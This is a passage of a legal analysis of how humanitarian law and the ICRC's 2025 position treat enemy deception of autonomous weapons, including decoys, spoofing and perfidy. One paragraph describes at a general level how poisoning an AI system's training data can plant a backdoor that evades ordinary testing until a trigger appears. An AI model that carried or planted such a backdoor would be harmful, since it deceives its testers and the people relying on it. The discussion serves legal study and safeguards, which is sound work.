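The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) took up much of the ICRC's proposal. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This is narrower than the ICRC's first ban because it covers use but not design, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to explain the effects. Since the test depends on the circumstances, using the same weapon could be lawful in one place and unlawful in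 another.

The December draft said that states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. That would deal with one of the ICRC's two main examples of an unpredictable weapon, although the draft did not contain the word "predictable". The draft also said that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure that the weapon can be deactivated in time.

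By July 2026 a new draft had added the predictability clause. In its August working paper, the ICRC argued that this clause, together with the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. It objected that the draft contained no ban on targeting people and no longer restricted attacks to military objectives by nature. It still called the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

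On 3 September Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented a revised draft. According to a United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the terms in the predictability clause as agreed legal language. He kept the clause because many others valued it, and added wording to clarify what the terms required.

The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the report defines these weapons by what they can do, and that the definition can cover a whole network of sensors and software. The weapon's parts may then change from one attack to the next. Each additional sensor might also give an enemy another place to introduce false signals, though Sari does not discuss this.

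The predictability clause was still in the draft one day before the report was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting the following week, in den Bosch's summary of the adopted report mentioned a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood", but did not mention predictability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. These accounts do not establish whether the word "predictable" survived.

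### No mandate to negotiate a treaty

The adopted report is not a treaty, and some states joined the consensus on that understanding. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that the clauses containing "must" only reflected obligations each state already had, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

Others wanted to use the report for that purpose. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that it did not fully reflect the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol due by 2028. Seven countries wanted a draft in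 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold took as a sign of broad support for international controls on AI weapons.

That majority could not decide the matter because the expert group had recommended that the review conference settle its future work by consensus. The conference ended its discussion on 20 November without agreeing to negotiate a protocol, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It extended the group's drafting work to 2028 and left the group to recommend whether the resulting text should be legally binding.

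## Enemy deception in the ICRC's legal argument of 2025

The ICRC discussed enemy deception in its 2019 papers but left it out of its 2021 case for a treaty. In October 2025 it raised the subject again, arguing that commanders must understand enemy deception before they can lawfully use an autonomous weapon.

### Between 2021 and 2025

In the intervening years, the ICRC mentioned deception only outside its argument for a ban. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems* (2022) reports that panellists at a workshop that February called image-recognition software "brittle" and said opponents' countermeasures can manipulate it. One of the three panellists was the ICRC's chief legal officer, but the published summary does not identify who made these remarks.

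In March 2024 the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposed treaty wording that would require users to be able to understand, predict and explain how a weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances. The ICRC said this meant understanding the sensors, the target profile and the potential effects, "including any risk of error or malfunction". It did not mention spoofing, and a spoofed weapon may not be malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, since its sensors and software can be working as their makers intended. A month later the ICRC's president defended the ban by pointing to opaque machine learning.

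The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, repeats the formula about error and malfunction when it discusses autonomous weapons. It mentions deception only when it discusses decision-support software, which gives military staff analyses and recommendations. The ICRC warned that adversaries use deception and keep changing their tactics, so data from before a war may soon become unrepresentative. It recommended testing this software against an adversary's likely "deception strategies". It made no such recommendation for autonomous weapons, although they arguably need the testing more, because no person checks the software's output before the weapon strikes.

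### What the ICRC added in October 2025

The ICRC's October 2025 paper first mentions deception when describing current military practice. The ICRC warns that hacking, spoofing, deceptive countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other weapons may exploit weaknesses in a weapon's hardware or software and so endanger civilians. Because these problems are less common in peacetime, it concludes that armed conflict makes the operation of autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable".

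This compares war with peace, and the same could be said of a radio or a satnav. It does not establish that autonomous weapons are less reliable than other weapons, or that they are unlawful.

In its discussion of indiscriminate attacks, the ICRC says that commanders violate the ban on such attacks if they use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain in the specific circumstances. It calls this "tantamount to blind firing". It says commanders must understand, among other things, the risk of tampering and how the system would react to spoofing and other countermeasures. Knowing how often a weapon makes mistakes in ordinary tests is therefore not enough if the commander has no idea what it does when an enemy tries to fool it.

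The ICRC's view of when an attack begins makes this duty more demanding. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, although it acknowledges that views differ. On this view, the commander has to judge all the possible strikes before any of them happens, for the whole area and period of operation, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. If the enemy is likely to put out decoys an hour after activation, the commander has to take them into account.

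### A limit on uses more than on designs

In 2021 the ICRC proposed a single ban on weapons "designed or used" in such a way that their effects cannot be sufficiently understood. In 2025 it justified the ban on certain designs and the ban on certain uses separately, basing the first on the rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and the second on the rule against indiscriminate attacks. It mentioned spoofing only in connection with the ban on certain uses.

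The argument about design relies on opacity, software that changes how it functions after an attack has begun, and swarms. A swarm is a group of coordinated weapons that together may behave in ways nobody planned. The ICRC says users could at best estimate the probability of different outcomes based on the conditions they anticipate, and doubts that this would let a commander direct the swarm or limit its effects. An enemy who deliberately creates unexpected conditions would make these estimates worse, but the ICRC does not make that point.

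Vulnerability to spoofing could still justify a ban on a weapon's design. The ICRC calls reliability in selecting targets critical to whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and says the weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. Because armed forces should normally expect deception in war, a design so easy to fool that nobody could lawfully use the weapon against an ordinary enemy would fail this test. The ICRC has not drawn this conclusion, which would probably apply only to very vulnerable weapons or to those meant for places full of civilians.

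The ICRC does not mention deception when it discusses proportionality, precautions or legal reviews. Its final recommendations repeat the 2024 phrase about error or malfunction, and the executive summary the ICRC added when it reissued the paper also omits deception.

However, some of the general duties in those sections would matter when an enemy tries to deceive a weapon. Commanders must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need, and in the ICRC's view they can't meet the duty to take precautions just by relying on a technical feature of the weapon. A sensor meant to reject decoys would presumably be one. Legal reviewers, who judge a weapon by its expected use, should also ask what an enemy is likely to do to it.

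### Guided bombs, smoke and false satellite signals

The ICRC explains the commander's duty by comparing autonomous weapons with precision-guided munitions, which are usually not autonomous weapons because a person has chosen the target. A laser-guided bomb steers towards laser light reflected from its target, so a smokescreen can send it off course. Smoke does not affect a GPS-guided bomb, but false satellite signals might. A commander facing an enemy with smoke generators has to know which kind of bomb the aircraft is carrying to judge whether the attack would be lawful, or even useful. The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon must similarly understand what its sensors measure, how its algorithms process the measurements, and whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures could affect them.

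An obvious objection is that guided bombs are lawful even though an enemy can deceive them. If vulnerability to deception made a weapon unlawful, armed forces would have to give up much of their arsenal. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) lists smokescreens, thermal camouflage and jammers as familiar countermeasures, and says that these don't reduce the attacker's duties towards civilians. Kwik is a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague.

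The objection would defeat a ban on every weapon that an enemy can spoof, but the ICRC has not proposed one. In its analogy, the ICRC asks users of both kinds of weapon to understand how deception affects the weapon they use. This is harder with an autonomous weapon, because deception usually makes a guided bomb miss its chosen target but can also make an autonomous weapon attack something that nobody chose. The commander therefore has to consider everything in the area that an enemy could make resemble the target profile.

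### A troop carrier and its decoys

One of the ICRC's examples is a weapon that a commander activates against a type of enemy troop carrier. The ICRC says the attack is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. It does not say what happens if the enemy also uses decoys.

Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering weapon over ten square kilometres of farmland for an hour. Its target profile combines the shape and engine heat of an armoured troop carrier, which is a military objective by nature. Intelligence officers believe the enemy has two real carriers there and eight inflatable dummies with heaters inside. The weapon cannot distinguish the dummies from the real carriers.

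If all ten are in empty fields, the attack is wasteful but probably lawful. On average, four out of five strikes would hit a dummy, but the dummies belong to the enemy's forces and no civilians are nearby.

Suppose some of the ten are next to houses, and the commander does not know whether those are real. Each has a one in five chance of being a real carrier, so the expected military advantage of striking it is about a fifth of what it would be without the decoys. Civilian harm that was proportionate before may now be excessive. In the ICRC's view, the commander also has to assess each possible strike separately, unless the strikes are part of a larger concerted attack. Destroying a real carrier in a field would therefore not normally justify hitting a dummy beside a house.

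The enemy might also fit civilian buses with panels and heaters that make them match the profile. If the commander has reports of this, civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger strikes, and activating the weapon where the buses run would be an indiscriminate attack under the ICRC's example.

Before activating the weapon, the commander would therefore need to know:

- what the sensors measure, and which real or fake objects in the area could match the profile;
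- which decoys and disguises the enemy has used or is likely to have;
- where civilians and civilian vehicles will be during the hour, including near possible decoys;
- how many strikes the weapon can make, and whether anyone can stop it if it starts hitting the wrong things.

The ICRC says it is an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing what, if anything, besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it. The commander only has to know this for the circumstances of use, so the requirement need not rule out neural networks altogether, even though nobody can list every object that one might mistake for a troop carrier. The commander would not need such a list in a closed military area with no civilian objects, but on farmland with a public road running through it, the commander would have to find out which passing traffic might trigger the weapon, or not activate it.

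Deception that nobody could have anticipated is different, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The ICRC likewise refers to "reasonably foreseeable" changes and to a user who is "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. But it also tells users to consider "possible" deception, a broader term, and does not say how hard they must try to imagine tricks the enemy has never used.

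### Remote control and jammed links

Supporters of autonomy could argue that if interference counts against autonomous weapons, it should also count against remote-controlled ones, since an enemy can jam or hack a drone's link to its operator.

This seems right for hacking, but jamming and spoofing tend to have different results. If a drone cannot fire without an operator's command, jamming the link stops it from attacking. This is bad for the operator's side but usually not for civilians. A spoofed autonomous weapon may attack the wrong target.

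The harder problem for the ICRC is that it wants people to supervise the autonomous weapons it would allow, and supervisors would often need the same kind of link. The ICRC partly accepted this in its 2024 submission. It asked for supervision and timely intervention only "to the maximum extent feasible", and said weapons that do not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise themselves. This would limit how long a deceived weapon stays dangerous, but would not prevent a mistaken strike before then. If an enemy can both jam the link and spoof the sensors, civilians' safety would depend mainly on the limits on area, time and number of strikes, and on their not being in the area.

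Jamming does not automatically justify using an autonomous weapon either. The ICRC argues that feasible precautions include those that would have been possible with a different weapon or method. If artillery with a human observer could destroy the troop carriers with less danger to civilians, the commander may have to use it, even though enemy jamming has made remote-controlled drones useless.

### Could better engineering solve the problem?

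Researchers have made some detectors much harder to fool, although attackers have often adapted. If the defences keep improving, a commander may one day have good evidence that an autonomous weapon ignores almost every decoy an enemy could build.

The ICRC asks users to predict a weapon's effects with a "reasonable degree of certainty", so a weapon that is hard to deceive could be lawful in more places than one that is easily deceived. An advantage of treating deception as a question about use is that a rule about what the user must know can stay the same as the technology changes. A permanent ban on a design because current software is easy to fool might become outdated.

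Kwik reports that William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, reads Additional Protocol I as already requiring some robustness. On this reading, armed forces must do everything feasible to protect their systems against known kinds of cyber interference that would make the systems' use indiscriminate.

A weapon that is robust against decoys could still be vulnerable to poisoning, which Kwik describes as an enemy corrupting the data that a system learns from. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that stays inactive until the system meets a trigger the enemy has chosen, so ordinary tests may miss it. Developers make poisoning easier when they use public data without checking its source or pay outsiders to label their data. Kwik notes that even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones.

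A commander in the field cannot inspect the training data. Kwik proposes that commanders trust their own military's legal review of a weapon, provided they watch for signs that the enemy has compromised the weapon. This makes the ICRC's knowledge requirement more realistic, because commanders can rely on what reviewers and engineers have found, but it also makes the quality of the review more important.

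### Ruses, perfidy and the enemy's share of the blame

It may seem unfair to blame a commander whose weapon hits a bus that the enemy disguised as a troop carrier. The ICRC leaves accountability outside the scope of its 2025 paper, and Kwik observes in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* that few people have studied how the specific rules of humanitarian law apply to tricks against AI.

Most deception in war is legal. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, published by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful tricks, called ruses of war. The inflatable troop carriers are ruses, so the enemy can lawfully put them in an empty field.

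Perfidy means inviting an opponent to believe that the law protects someone, with intent to betray that belief. Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary in this way. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and then kills a person who comes to help.

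It is unclear whether anyone can commit perfidy against software. An enemy might put a pattern on a troop carrier that makes an autonomous weapon classify it as an ambulance, and soldiers in the carrier might then attack. Kwik leans towards reading the rule against perfidy as being about deceiving human beings, because a machine only executes its program. He thinks there is a stronger argument for calling the act perfidy if the false label leads a human operator to call off a strike.

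Perfidy involves making a target look protected, so disguising a bus carrying protected people as a target is not perfidy. Kwik argues, however, that an enemy who does this to get civilians killed is attacking them with someone else's weapon, and may be committing a war crime.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an enemy only wants the weapon to waste its missiles but can foresee that civilians will die. According to Kwik, the Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts, makes a hacker responsible as an attacker if he intends indiscriminate strikes, but apparently not if he merely foresees them. Kwik would hold the enemy responsible for foreseeable harm too, because even a careful user may be unable to detect a pattern designed to be imperceptible.

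In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Boothby writes that there is a strong argument for treating a state as the attacker if it takes complete control of an incoming weapon and uses it to cause harm. If the state deflects the weapon without choosing another target, the state that fired it probably remains the attacker. He expects many cases between these two to be difficult. The disguised bus seems to be one of them, because the enemy has chosen what the weapon may hit without taking control of it.

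Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations towards civilians. Kwik applies this rule to deceived AI systems but limits the user's responsibility to deception that is foreseeable and identifiable. A commander who had reports of disguised buses and activated the weapon anyway could share responsibility with the enemy, while one who had no way of knowing might not have broken the law. But decoys are a lawful and ordinary part of war, so a commander could rarely claim to have had no reason to expect any.
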